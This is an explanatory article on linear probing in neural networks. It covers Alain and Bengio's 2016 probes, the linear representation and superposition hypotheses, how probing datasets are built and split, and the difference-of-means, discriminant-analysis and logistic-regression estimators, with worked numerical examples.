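# Linear probing: recovering how a neural network encodes a concept

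## What is a linear probe, and what is it meant to find out?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network to learn whether the network encodes some property of its input. The property can be the part of speech of a word, the mood of a review or the year a song came out. Researchers run many inputs through the network, record the numbers it computes at one place inside, and train the probe to predict the property from those numbers. The network itself does not change during this process. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the name in 2016, in work on image classifiers. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies two 2015 studies of word vectors as perhaps the earliest examples of the idea.

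People want such a tool because training a neural network leaves no record of what the network has come to represent. Engineers choose the training procedure, which automatically adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. Some older translation software had grammar built in explicitly, where an engineer could look it up. A neural translation system has no such component, so in 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the internal vectors of one to find out how much syntax it had learned.

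### Layers, representations and concept values

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. Each new number is typically a weighted sum of the old ones, followed by a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero. The numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is called a neuron. The whole list, for one input at one chosen place in the network, is called the representation and written x. A list of two numbers gives a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three gives a point in a room. In the same way, a list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and we can talk about directions in that space.

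In a language model, the researcher has to choose a position in the text as well as a layer. Transformers, the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) gave Llama 2-7b, an open language model with 32 layers, short strings such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" and recorded the last token's residual-stream vector at each layer. The inputs covered 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, taken from a collection with release dates that Gurnee and Tegmark compiled.

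Here the concept is the release date, and for "Bohemian Rhapsody" the concept value, written z, is about 1975.8. That number comes from a catalogue and does not depend on the network. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) likewise defines a feature as a function of the input text alone, so a text is a question, or is about dogs, whether or not any model represents that. Everything else about the input that affects x (the band is British, the song is rock, the string contains an apostrophe) is called nuisance semantics, written ξ. The pairs (x, z) form the probing dataset. Modell fitted the probe on half of them and kept the other half for testing.

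### What "linear" means

Suppose that a layer computed only two numbers for each text, x₁ and x₂. Each text is then a point on a sheet of paper. Here are four songs, with invented values:

| Song | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1985 + 10 × (x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from 1963 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1965 |
| B, from 1967 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 1965 |
| C, from 2012 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2015 |
| D, from 2018 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2015 |

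When the songs are plotted, the old ones lie towards the upper left and the recent ones towards the lower right. The diagonal line x₁ = x₂ separates the two groups. A song falls on the old side if x₁ − x₂ is negative and on the recent side if it is positive.

That is a linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and compares the result with a threshold of zero. In the example, the weights are 1 and −1 and the offset b is 0. The weights form the probe vector w, which points at right angles to the dividing line. Moving a point in the direction of w raises the sum, while moving it parallel to the line leaves the sum unchanged. The arithmetic is the same with several thousand activations, but the sum has several thousand terms and the line becomes a flat boundary in a space with as many dimensions.

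A linear regression uses the same kind of sum without the threshold, so the sum, suitably scaled, is the prediction. The last column of the table shows these predictions for the four songs, each within three years of the true date. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives one formula for both cases, in which a function g turns the raw sum into a prediction. For regression, g leaves the sum unchanged, and for classification it converts the sums into probabilities for each class.

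A straight line can't separate every arrangement of points. If the recent songs sat in a cluster in the middle of the page and the old ones in a ring around them, a probe that could draw a circle would separate them, but any straight line would put some songs on the wrong side. These songs would have poor linear separability, which is the degree to which a flat boundary can divide the representations of different classes. Researchers deliberately restrict the probe to flat boundaries because a more flexible classifier might compute the property itself from other information in x, which would make it hard to credit the probe's success to the network.

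### Why a straight line might be enough

It is not obvious why a simple weighted sum should find anything in a complex network. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of representations, and the position of x along that direction gives the concept's value. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands roughly on "queen", so the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

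*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect networks to encode concepts as directions. Layers are built out of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept in a single step only if the concept lies along a direction. A probe with weights w computes the same weighted sum of x as such a neuron would.

Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. Its strong form covers all concepts, and its weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear probes across many models as support for the weak form, but they also list concepts that networks encode in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways. They call the hypothesis a useful approximation. People also mean somewhat different things by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family",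 whose members differ in which representations count as the same.

The related superposition hypothesis says that a representation is the sum of contributions from many concepts, possibly more than the space has dimensions. The vector for "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" would be the sum of contributions for 1975, rock, Britain, and so on.

A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues built a tiny network to show how. They trained it to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, in directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. These directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring ones are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active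 at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. Interference is smaller in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Their individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as they would if concepts shared neurons, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise for other reasons too. If the hypothesis is right, it explains why searching for a single "release year neuron" is likely to fail, and why a probe takes a weighted sum over all the neurons. The probe then has to separate the contribution of z from a total that also contains ξ.

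Linear probing is a supervised method because someone has to label the examples with the right answers. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each representation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for. Labels are useful when the concept is known in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers fitted to autoencoder features did not beat classifiers fitted to the original representations. But a probe can find only what somebody thought to label, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) also warns of confirmation bias, since people who named the concept beforehand tend to assume that the probe has captured it.

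### Readout, encoding and use

Researchers have drawn strong conclusions from probe scores. Belinkov collects examples from the early literature in which researchers took a good score as evidence that a representation is of high quality, that information in it is readable, or even that the network uses the property to do its own task. It helps to separate three questions.

One question is whether the concept can be read out of x easily. The probe's score measures this. For a classifier, the score is the share of test songs it puts on the correct side of the line. For a regression, it is R squared, the share of the variance in release dates that the predictions account for. For some purposes, a good readout is enough. A monitor that flags dangerous activity inside a model works if its flags are reliable, whatever the mechanism behind them.

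A probe can also be meant to find the direction or shape in which the network encodes the concept. If the release date of "Bohemian Rhapsody" were changed from 1975 to 2005 and everything else about the song stayed the same, its representation x would move. The direction of that movement is the encoding direction, a. If the path bends as the release date changes, no single direction describes it, and the object of interest is the whole curve, called the representation manifold. Modell fits probes to find such curves, but has to assume that release dates vary independently of everything else in the dataset, which is a strong assumption for real songs.

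We can learn little about direction from the score alone. In the table above, three probes separate old songs from recent ones without error: one with weights 1 and −1, one that checks only whether x₁ is greater than 3, and one that checks only whether x₂ is less than 2.5. The arrows for the last two are at right angles to each other. Settling on one w would not be enough either, because reading a concept and encoding it are different operations. Garg and colleagues draw a case with two features, "cat" and "happy", in which the vector that reads out "cat" perfectly points in a different direction from the one along which the network encodes it.

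Probing also leaves open whether the network uses the information the probe finds. In the two-number example, the later layers might use only x₂, or neither number. The probe would score the same either way, because its training never involves those layers. Belinkov explains that the original network serves only to produce the vectors, and its original task plays no further part in the experiment. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) also distinguishes between a concept that a probe can decode and one that the model relies on.

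To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change x and see whether the output changes. Modell did this for 1,400 of the songs, films and books, adding to each title's representation a vector meant to stand for a different year and then recording which release year Llama 2-7b gave. In the earlier layers, this often shifted the model's answers towards the chosen year, but the effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. The release date, however, became easier to read through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so in the last third of the network a probe could still find the date even though changing it there no longer affected the answer. Presumably the information needed from the title had already passed to the later tokens.

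## Why did Alain and Bengio introduce probes in 2016, and what did they find?

An image classifier passes a photograph through dozens of layers, and only the last one outputs an answer. During training, engineers mostly watch the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the answers are but not what each layer contributes. Alain and Bengio (2017), in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*, proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to every layer and comparing how many images each one misclassifies. They posted the first version in October 2016, presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017, and rewrote much of it in 2018.

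### Later layers cannot hold more information about the label

Probes came out of a puzzle about information. The last layer of an image classifier can't contain more information, in the technical sense, about the animal in a photograph than the first layer does. Yet a good classifier can name the animal from its last layer and not from its first.

The technical measure is mutual information, written I(A; B): the amount by which learning B reduces our uncertainty about A. If the question is whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion, there is at most one bit to learn, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Let z be that answer, x₀ the pixels, and x₁ and x₂ the representations at the first two layers. Each layer computes its numbers from the layer before and from nothing else, so whatever x₂ reveals about z has to come through x₁, and whatever x₁ reveals has to come through x₀. A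 theorem called the data processing inequality covers chains of this kind:

I(z; x₂) ≤ I(z; x₁) ≤ I(z; x₀)

A layer can preserve or lose information about the label, but it can't add any. For example, a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero turns both −1 and −5 into 0, so nothing after it can distinguish them.

A layer can lose information and still make two classes easier to separate. No straight line could separate the ring of old songs from the cluster of recent ones inside it. If a layer replaces each song's two coordinates with its distance from the middle, it discards the song's direction and adds no information about its age. But a threshold on that distance separates old songs from recent ones, because the layer has already done the nonlinear calculation that a linear probe cannot do.

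Alain and Bengio make the same point with a picture of a lion beside a hex dump, which is the raw contents of an image file printed as rows of digits and letters. The dump contains everything needed to reconstruct a picture, but a person deciding whether to run from the lion can use only the picture. Information becomes easier to use from layer to layer in a network. Mutual information doesn't measure this change, because it stays the same under any reversible scrambling of the data.

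### A thermometer at every layer

Alain and Bengio therefore needed a measure that depends on the form of the representation, and they chose the error of the best linear classifier. They chose it mainly because the network's own last layer is a linear classifier. The earlier layers have to produce a representation that the last layer can use, so a probe at layer 10 shows how close the network is to such a representation at that point.

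Linear probes can also be trained reliably, because fitting a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem. The loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the weights, with no separate hollows where training could get stuck. A poor score is therefore less likely to result from an unlucky training run. Several people suggested probes with more than one layer to Alain and Bengio, who thought this was premature, partly because training such probes is no longer a convex problem.

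In their formula, a probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is their symbol for the representation x. The matrix W has one row for each class, and each row is a probe vector w, so Wh + b is a list of weighted sums, one per class. The softmax function turns the list into probabilities by raising e to the power of each sum and dividing by the total. With two classes, this comes down to the single weighted sum and threshold of the song example. Training adjusts W and b so that the correct class gets a high probability.

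Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. But a probe could change the network it is measuring. Neural networks learn by sending a correction signal, the gradient, backwards from the loss through every layer. If the probe's gradient reached the network, it would make the layer's output easier to classify, and the probe would then measure its own effect. They therefore block the gradient where the probe attaches. In diagrams, they propose marking this with the symbol for a diode, an electrical component that lets current through in only one direction.

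Probing large networks took a lot of computation. One probe position in Inception v3, a Google image classifier, has 426,320 activations. With 1,000 classes, a full probe there would need about 426 million weights, many times more than the network itself. Alain and Bengio describe three ways to shrink the input. The probe can use the same random subset of the activations each time. It can use a projection of the activations into fewer dimensions, though the projection matrix may be enormous. In an image network, where the activations form a stack of grids, it can use the average of each grid. For a network that has finished training, they also found it quicker to save the activations to disk first. ResNet-50, another image classifier, could process about 100 images a second, while a probe could read the saved activations of 6,000 images a second.

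### The purpose changed between versions

In October 2016, Alain and Bengio defined a new notion of information, how well an optimal linear classifier can do with a layer's features, to replace the one that had led to the puzzle. They also expected probes to directly affect how people design networks. Their example was the auxiliary head in Inception, an extra classifier halfway through the network whose errors, unlike a probe's, feed back into training. Designers used it because it seemed to help, and probes might show why.

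In the more modest 2018 abstract, Alain and Bengio propose to "monitor the features at every layer" and measure how suitable they are for classification. The paper still includes the argument about information, but as the history of the idea, and it now presents probes as a measuring instrument rather than a new notion of information. The abstract also adds an empirical claim that linear separability increases monotonically with depth, meaning that it rises at each layer.

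The later wording is easier to defend. If information meant what a linear classifier can extract, the ring of songs would contain no information about age until some layer computed the distance from the middle.

### What the probes measured

The smallest experiment used a standard convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. Alain and Bengio fitted probes before training, when the network's weights were still random. The test error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across these random layers, with the largest drop at the first step that sets negative numbers to zero. Random weights alone could not separate digits that a straight boundary had failed to separate in the pixels, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. After training, the error fell at almost every layer. Since the error also fell in the untrained network, a good probe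 score at some layer doesn't show that the network learned anything there.

ResNet-50 sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each of its blocks adds a correction to the representation it receives, and people had wondered whether the blocks refine one representation gradually or whether something more abrupt happens. The probe on the input pixels had a validation error of 0.99, hardly better than the 0.999 expected from guessing. The error then fell gradually to 0.31 at the last block. This favours gradual refinement, at least for the image's class.

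Alain and Bengio placed 17 probes on Inception v3 and gave each one 1,000 randomly chosen activations. They admit that this comparison was unfair, because some positions had about 4,000 activations and kept a quarter of them, while most of the others had more than 100,000 and lost over 99 percent. This could explain part of the apparent improvement with depth, but the ResNet-50 result, which relied on averaging instead, makes it unlikely to explain all of it. They also followed the probes over the two weeks of training to see whether the auxiliary head learned faster than the main output, and found that it did, but only slightly.

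Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault that could not be seen from the training loss. They built a network of 128 layers with 128 neurons each to classify MNIST digits, a task that needs far fewer layers. Networks like this normally fail to train, but this one trained successfully once they added a skip connection that carried the input straight to the middle of the network. Probes then showed that the network was using only 64 of its layers to classify the digits, and that no useful signal was passing through the first half, even though its weights were not zero.

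None of this explains why the error falls so steadily from layer to layer. The training loss directly pushes only the last layer to be linearly separable. Alain and Bengio treated the steady improvement as an indirect consequence of that pressure and thought it deserved deeper investigation.

### Earlier and parallel work

Five years before Alain and Bengio introduced probes, Montavon, Braun and Müller asked whether representations become simpler and more accurate with depth, in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (2011), a journal article which Bengio handled as editor. They took 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 of objects. At each layer they computed how similar every pair of images was, summarised the similarities by their d most important components, and fitted a linear model to those components. A good representation gives a low error with a small d. They found that the error for a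 given d fell from layer to layer.

Their measure is less direct than a probe, because a nonlinear similarity step comes between the activations and the linear model. But they went further in one respect, by training some networks only to detect whether an image was upside down and then measuring how well the layers represented the digit or object in it. This training did not improve the representation of the classes in a plain network, but it did in the first layers of a convolutional network, even though that network was never trained to classify them.

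Two studies of word vectors in 2015 were closer to probing as people now practise it. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which a word occurs, so there are no layers to compare. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, case, gender, tense and other grammatical properties from single word vectors in seven languages. He chose linear classifiers for a geometric reason. If two points fall into the same class, so does every point on the line between them, because each class's score changes evenly along that line. High accuracy therefore means that the words of a class lie together in one region without holes or dents. For one common type of vector, the classifiers got 94.4 percent of parts of speech right, while an earlier study that used automatic clustering on such vectors reached between 81 and 86 percent.

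Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, looked for facts about the world in the vectors of 260 countries. They fitted logistic regressions to predict database entries, such as latitude, fertility rate and World Bank membership, from the vectors, and tested them on countries not used in the fitting. For yes-or-no attributes, the accuracy was 0.90, against 0.86 for always guessing the more common answer. For numerical attributes, the predictions missed a country's true place in the ranking by an average of 22 percent of the ranking's length, against 35 percent for a baseline that always predicted the mean.

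Telephone calling codes were among the best predictions. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African and codes beginning with 4 are in western and northern Europe, so the regression could get the code from the location. The regression did worse than the baseline on the numerical ISO code, which follows roughly alphabetical order.

Shi, Padhi and Knight published *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016) within weeks of the first version of the probes paper. They predicted whether an English sentence was active or passive from the vector that an English-to-French translation system computes for the whole sentence. The accuracy was 92.8 percent, compared with 82.8 percent for always answering "active". The same test on a similar network trained only to repeat the English sentence gave 82.7 percent. Learning to translate into French seems to make a sentence's voice easier to read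 from the vector, whereas a network can evidently learn to copy a sentence without this happening. Comparing the two training tasks gives stronger evidence than either score alone.

Belinkov describes the work on vision and language as concurrent. The language researchers were already studying properties that nobody had trained the network to output. Alain and Bengio contributed the name "probe", the blocked gradient and the practice of attaching the same simple classifier at every depth.

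### From the network's own labels to any concept

Almost all the probes in the 2016 paper and its revisions predict the same label that the network was trained to predict. The probes on the digit network predict digits, and those on ResNet-50 predict ImageNet classes. This suited the paper's aim of following the network's progress on its own task. It also avoids a difficulty in later work, where it can be unclear whether the network has any use for the probed concept. An image classifier clearly has a use for the class of the image.

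Alain and Bengio always report an error rate, which measures linear separability. They do not examine the weights in W or make any claim about the direction in which a network encodes a digit or an animal. Two probes with the same error and quite different weights were equivalent for their purpose, so they did not need to assume that the label varies independently of the rest of the image. If every lion in the dataset stood in yellow grass, a probe that relied on the grass would still correctly measure how separable the classes were in that dataset.

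In the revised paper, Alain and Bengio point out that a probe can use other labels. They write that placing probes throughout a model amounts to asking whether information about "factor ____" is present in a given part of it, and they leave the blank for the reader to fill. Later researchers used nearly the same fitting procedure to probe for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, release dates and much else, but they wanted to draw different conclusions from the results.

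### Does separability always rise with depth?

The claim makes sense for image classifiers probed for their own labels, because the last layer has to separate the same classes as the probe. It is harder to justify for language models, because their last layer has to predict the next token and the probe is usually trained on a different concept.

In some cases the curve still rises to the end. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that scientific abstracts from six fields became easier to separate towards the final layers, based on a linear classifier for each of the 15 pairs of fields. The paper's explanation is that the last layer computes scores for the next word by a linear operation, so information that matters for the choice of word should be linearly readable by then. This is plausible, because a field such as biology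 or mathematics affects the choice of nearly every word in an abstract, but a rising curve can't confirm it.

More often, accuracy rises with depth and then levels off. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reported this pattern for the level of thinking that a question demands, measured on a scale that teachers use. The pattern for release dates in Llama 2-7b, described in the previous section, was similar.

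Probe accuracy can also fall in later layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect studies of sentiment and toxic language in which both probe accuracy and the effect of changing the representation peak in the middle layers and decline towards the last. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that, in most of the models tested, probes for whether a mathematical problem is solvable did best in the middle or later layers, such as layer 16 in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and then levelled off or got slightly worse.

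Model size may also affect how probing accuracy changes with depth. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) probes three versions of GPT-2 for what kind of task an input belongs to. Accuracy rose steadily with depth in the two larger versions. In the smallest, distilgpt2, it peaked around layers 5 and 6 and then flattened or declined. But distilgpt2 has only six layers, so its peak is very near the end, which makes it a weak exception to the steady rise.

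There was already evidence in 2016 that the best layer for reading a concept depends on the concept. In the two-layer translation system that Shi and colleagues studied, a word's part of speech was easier to read from the lower layer, and the tense of the sentence from the upper one.

The monotonic rise was therefore found for classifiers probed for their own labels, and it does not carry over to concepts in general. For other concepts, accuracy can fall with depth because a layer can discard information that later layers don't need, which the data processing inequality allows. Accuracy can also fall if the network keeps the information in a form that a flat boundary can't use. A linear probe can't distinguish between these two cases.

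### Why linear structure forms during training

Later research has partly answered the request for a deeper investigation, though mostly for a related property. Several theorists have shown that training with softmax and cross-entropy, the loss used for both classifiers and language models, favours linear structure. But Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known of these results apply only to the last layer, which contains the linear readout. These results therefore don't justify using probes in the middle of a network, though some people cite them for that purpose.

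In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out what happens in earlier layers and over the course of training. In their model, every input has a shape (square or circle) and a colour (red or blue). Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a direction for shape among red inputs, and the same subtraction for blue inputs gives another. They call the cosine similarity of these directions the abstraction score, α. The two directions are the same when α = 1 and at right angles when α = 0, in which case a shape probe fitted to red inputs would do no better than chance on blue ones.

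They solved the model exactly for linear networks, which have no step such as setting negative numbers to zero. The final score depends on the inputs, on the training targets, and on the number of hidden layers L:

arctanh α(final) = [arctanh α(inputs) + L × arctanh α(targets)] / (L + 1)

The formula is a weighted average of the scores of the inputs and the targets, except that the arctanh function stretches the scale near 1. Adding layers puts more weight on the targets. If the inputs have a score of 0 and the targets a score of 0.9, the last layer has a score of 0.63 with one hidden layer and 0.80 with three. Within one network, the score moves step by step from that of the inputs to that of the last layer. Depth therefore helps if the targets are more abstract than the inputs and hurts if they are less abstract. Labels that name shape and colour separately have a score of 1. Next-token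 prediction has noisier targets, so the theory guarantees less there.

During training, the score typically overshoots its final value and then comes back down. The smaller the initial random weights, the closer the peak is to 1 and the longer the score stays near it, possibly longer than any practical training run.

The exact solution relies on strong assumptions, including that there are only two concepts, that the dataset is symmetrical, and that the output layer is always at its optimum. Small image networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes still followed the main predictions, even though this setup violated several of the assumptions. Deeper networks ended with higher scores, and in a network of depth eight the score rose from layer to layer.

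The abstraction score differs from the separability that Alain and Bengio measured, and the two can move in opposite directions. A linear network can't make classes separable if they weren't separable in its input, but it can raise the abstraction score. In the untrained digit network, the biggest gain in separability came from a nonlinear step. Yang and colleagues prove, for very wide networks and two common types of nonlinearity, that such a step never strengthens a positive abstraction score and generally weakens it, which means the directions become less consistent.

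They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, with 18 bilingual concepts such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation. Just before the point where they read the representation, they replaced the nonlinear function with one that leaves its input unchanged. The abstraction score rose for all 18 concepts. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

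## How is a probe built and fitted?

Any standard statistics package can fit a linear probe. Much of the result depends on which inputs researchers choose, where in the network they probe, and how they divide the data. It also depends on the estimator, the rule that turns the data into a probe vector w.

### Collecting the pairs

Researchers start with a concept whose value they know for many inputs. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six collections, including 39,585 places with their coordinates and the 31,321 songs, films and books from which Modell's inputs came. They left out places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 page views over three years. If a place rarely appeared in a network's training text, we can learn little about how the network encodes location from a probe's failure to locate that place.

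It helps if the inputs differ in little besides the concept. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Both messages in a pair were about the same topic, with one expressing pleasure and the other annoyance.

In a language model, the next choice is which token's vector to probe. Each vector can draw only on its own token and the ones before it, so most people use the last token. But that token's vector also carries information about the last word itself. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the last word's vectors sometimes clustered by word, so that true and false statements ending in "China" were grouped together. They therefore used the punctuation mark after each statement.

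They had chosen that position because of an experiment. They gave the model a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced one vector at a time with the corresponding vector from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacing the vectors at the end of the statement and at the punctuation mark had a large effect. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly predicted the dates of news headlines better from a full stop added after the headline than from its last word. For longer texts, researchers may average the vectors over many tokens. The deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) use the average over the whole response except its last five tokens.

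People usually fit a separate probe at each of several layers and compare them, because a w fitted at one layer may be useless at another. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked 17 concepts through 29 language models. The cosine similarity between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of the layers where it became separable averaged only 0.285.

The probing dataset is then a table with one row per input. For the 31,321 works, the table for each layer of Llama-2-7b has 4,096 columns of activations, one per dimension of the representation, and one column of release dates. The activations total about 128 million per layer.

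### Dividing the data

A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can memorise its training examples, so only its performance on examples held out from training counts. Modell's even split between training and testing is one option, and using 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing is another. Many researchers also set aside a third portion, called the validation or development set, for choosing settings such as which layer to probe.

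Splitting the rows at random is often not enough. If the same word appears in several rows, some will land in the training set and some in the test set, and the probe can score well by recognising the word. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) keeps all the rows for a word in the same set, and Said and colleagues did the same for topics. *Inside-Out* (2025), which probes whether an answer to a factual question is correct, removes training questions whose facts overlap with the test set.

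Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole countries from the probe's training data. They worried that the network might represent only which country a place is in, and that a probe could still produce a passable map by adding up the country directions, each weighted by that country's latitude. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70b, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was held out. The probe tended to put the held-out countries in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the network represents location itself.

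### The estimators

For a yes-or-no concept, the simplest estimator is the difference of class means. It averages the representations with z = 1, averages those with z = 0, and subtracts:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

This method requires no optimisation, which makes it attractive when examples are few. People also use it when they plan to add w to representations to change the network's output. The formula does not account for how the representations spread around their averages.

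Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to Fisher in 1936, corrects for that spread:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. To compute it, we subtract each class's mean from its representations and measure how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which members of the same class differ a lot. This works well when both classes have a similar spread and there are enough examples to estimate Σ.

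Most probes for yes-or-no concepts use logistic regression, the two-class version of the softmax probe that Alain and Bengio fitted. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

p(z = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and training looks for the w and b that minimise

average of −log p(correct z | x) + λ‖w‖²

An example's loss is 0.1 if the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01, so confident mistakes count the most. The second term penalizes large weights. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to probe whether a sentence is grammatical.

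When the concept value is a number, such as a year, the usual choice is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors (z − w·x − b)². Ridge regression adds the same penalty λ‖w‖². If we first subtract the averages from the representations and the concept values, the solution has a closed form:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀz

X is the table of representations, z is the column of concept values, and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression for both dates and coordinates, fitting one w for latitude and another for longitude.

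Graded labels fall between categories and numbers. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) predicts the level of learners' essays on the CEFR, the European scale of language proficiency. Linear regression treats the steps between levels as equal. Ordinal regression also uses a single direction but lets the steps differ in size. Multiclass logistic regression gives each level its own direction and does not use their order.

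Researchers tune the penalty λ by cross-validation. They divide the training data into parts, fit the probe on all but one, score it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They do this for a range of λ and keep the value that scores best. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tries twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000, using a shortcut that approximates leaving out each example in turn. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) varies the method with the amount of data. With 4 to 12 examples it leaves out two at a time, with 13 to 128 it uses six parts, and with more than 128 it sets aside a fifth for validation.

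Because the penalty adds up weights from different neurons, the scale of each neuron's activations matters. A neuron whose activations run into the hundreds needs only a tiny weight, which adds little to the penalty. Researchers therefore often rescale every neuron to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, computing both from the training data alone. The fitted weights then apply to the rescaled neurons, so to compare w with directions in the original space, we have to divide each weight by its neuron's standard deviation.

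Choosing which layer to probe is also tuning. If we score twelve layers on the test set and report the best score, that score is partly luck. *Character Information in Language Models* avoids this by using other parts of the data to choose the layer, and estimates that choosing the best layer on the test set would have inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. This inflation is small, but it could reverse a close comparison.

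### Six points and three directions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and we have six labelled inputs. The inputs with z = 1 have the representations (2, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 2), and those with z = 0 have (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 0).

The class means are (3, 1) and (0, 1), so the mean difference is (3, 0), which points along (1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only the first neuron.

For discriminant analysis, we subtract the class means. The deviations are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1) in class 1, and (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in class 0. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 4, and so do those of the second. The products of the two coordinates add up to 3. Dividing by the six examples gives

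Σ = (1/6) × [4 3; 3 4]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its inverse is (6/7) × [4 −3; −3 4], and multiplying that by (3, 0) gives a vector along (4, −3).

The second neuron averages 1 in both classes, so it carries no information about z by itself. Discriminant analysis still gives it a substantial negative weight, because the two neurons tend to rise and fall together within each class, and subtracting some of the second cancels part of the spread in the first. The class means are 3.7 standard deviations apart along (1, 0) and 5.6 apart along (4, −3).

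Logistic regression without a penalty gives another answer. A straight line can separate these points perfectly, so once w does so, doubling it moves every probability closer to the right answer and lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction converges. Marks and Tegmark point out that this direction is that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary with the widest empty strip on either side. The closest points of the two classes here are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the direction is (1, −1).

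| Estimator | Direction of w | w·x for class 1 | w·x for class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, −1 |
| Discriminant analysis | (4, −3) | 5, 12, 10 | −3, −2, −4 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | (1, −1) | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, −1 |

With a suitable threshold, each of these vectors classifies all six points correctly, although (1, 0) and (1, −1) are 45 degrees apart. For readout, it hardly matters which one we call the concept's direction. Which one is closest to the encoding direction depends on what causes the spread within each class, and that can't be determined from the six labelled points.

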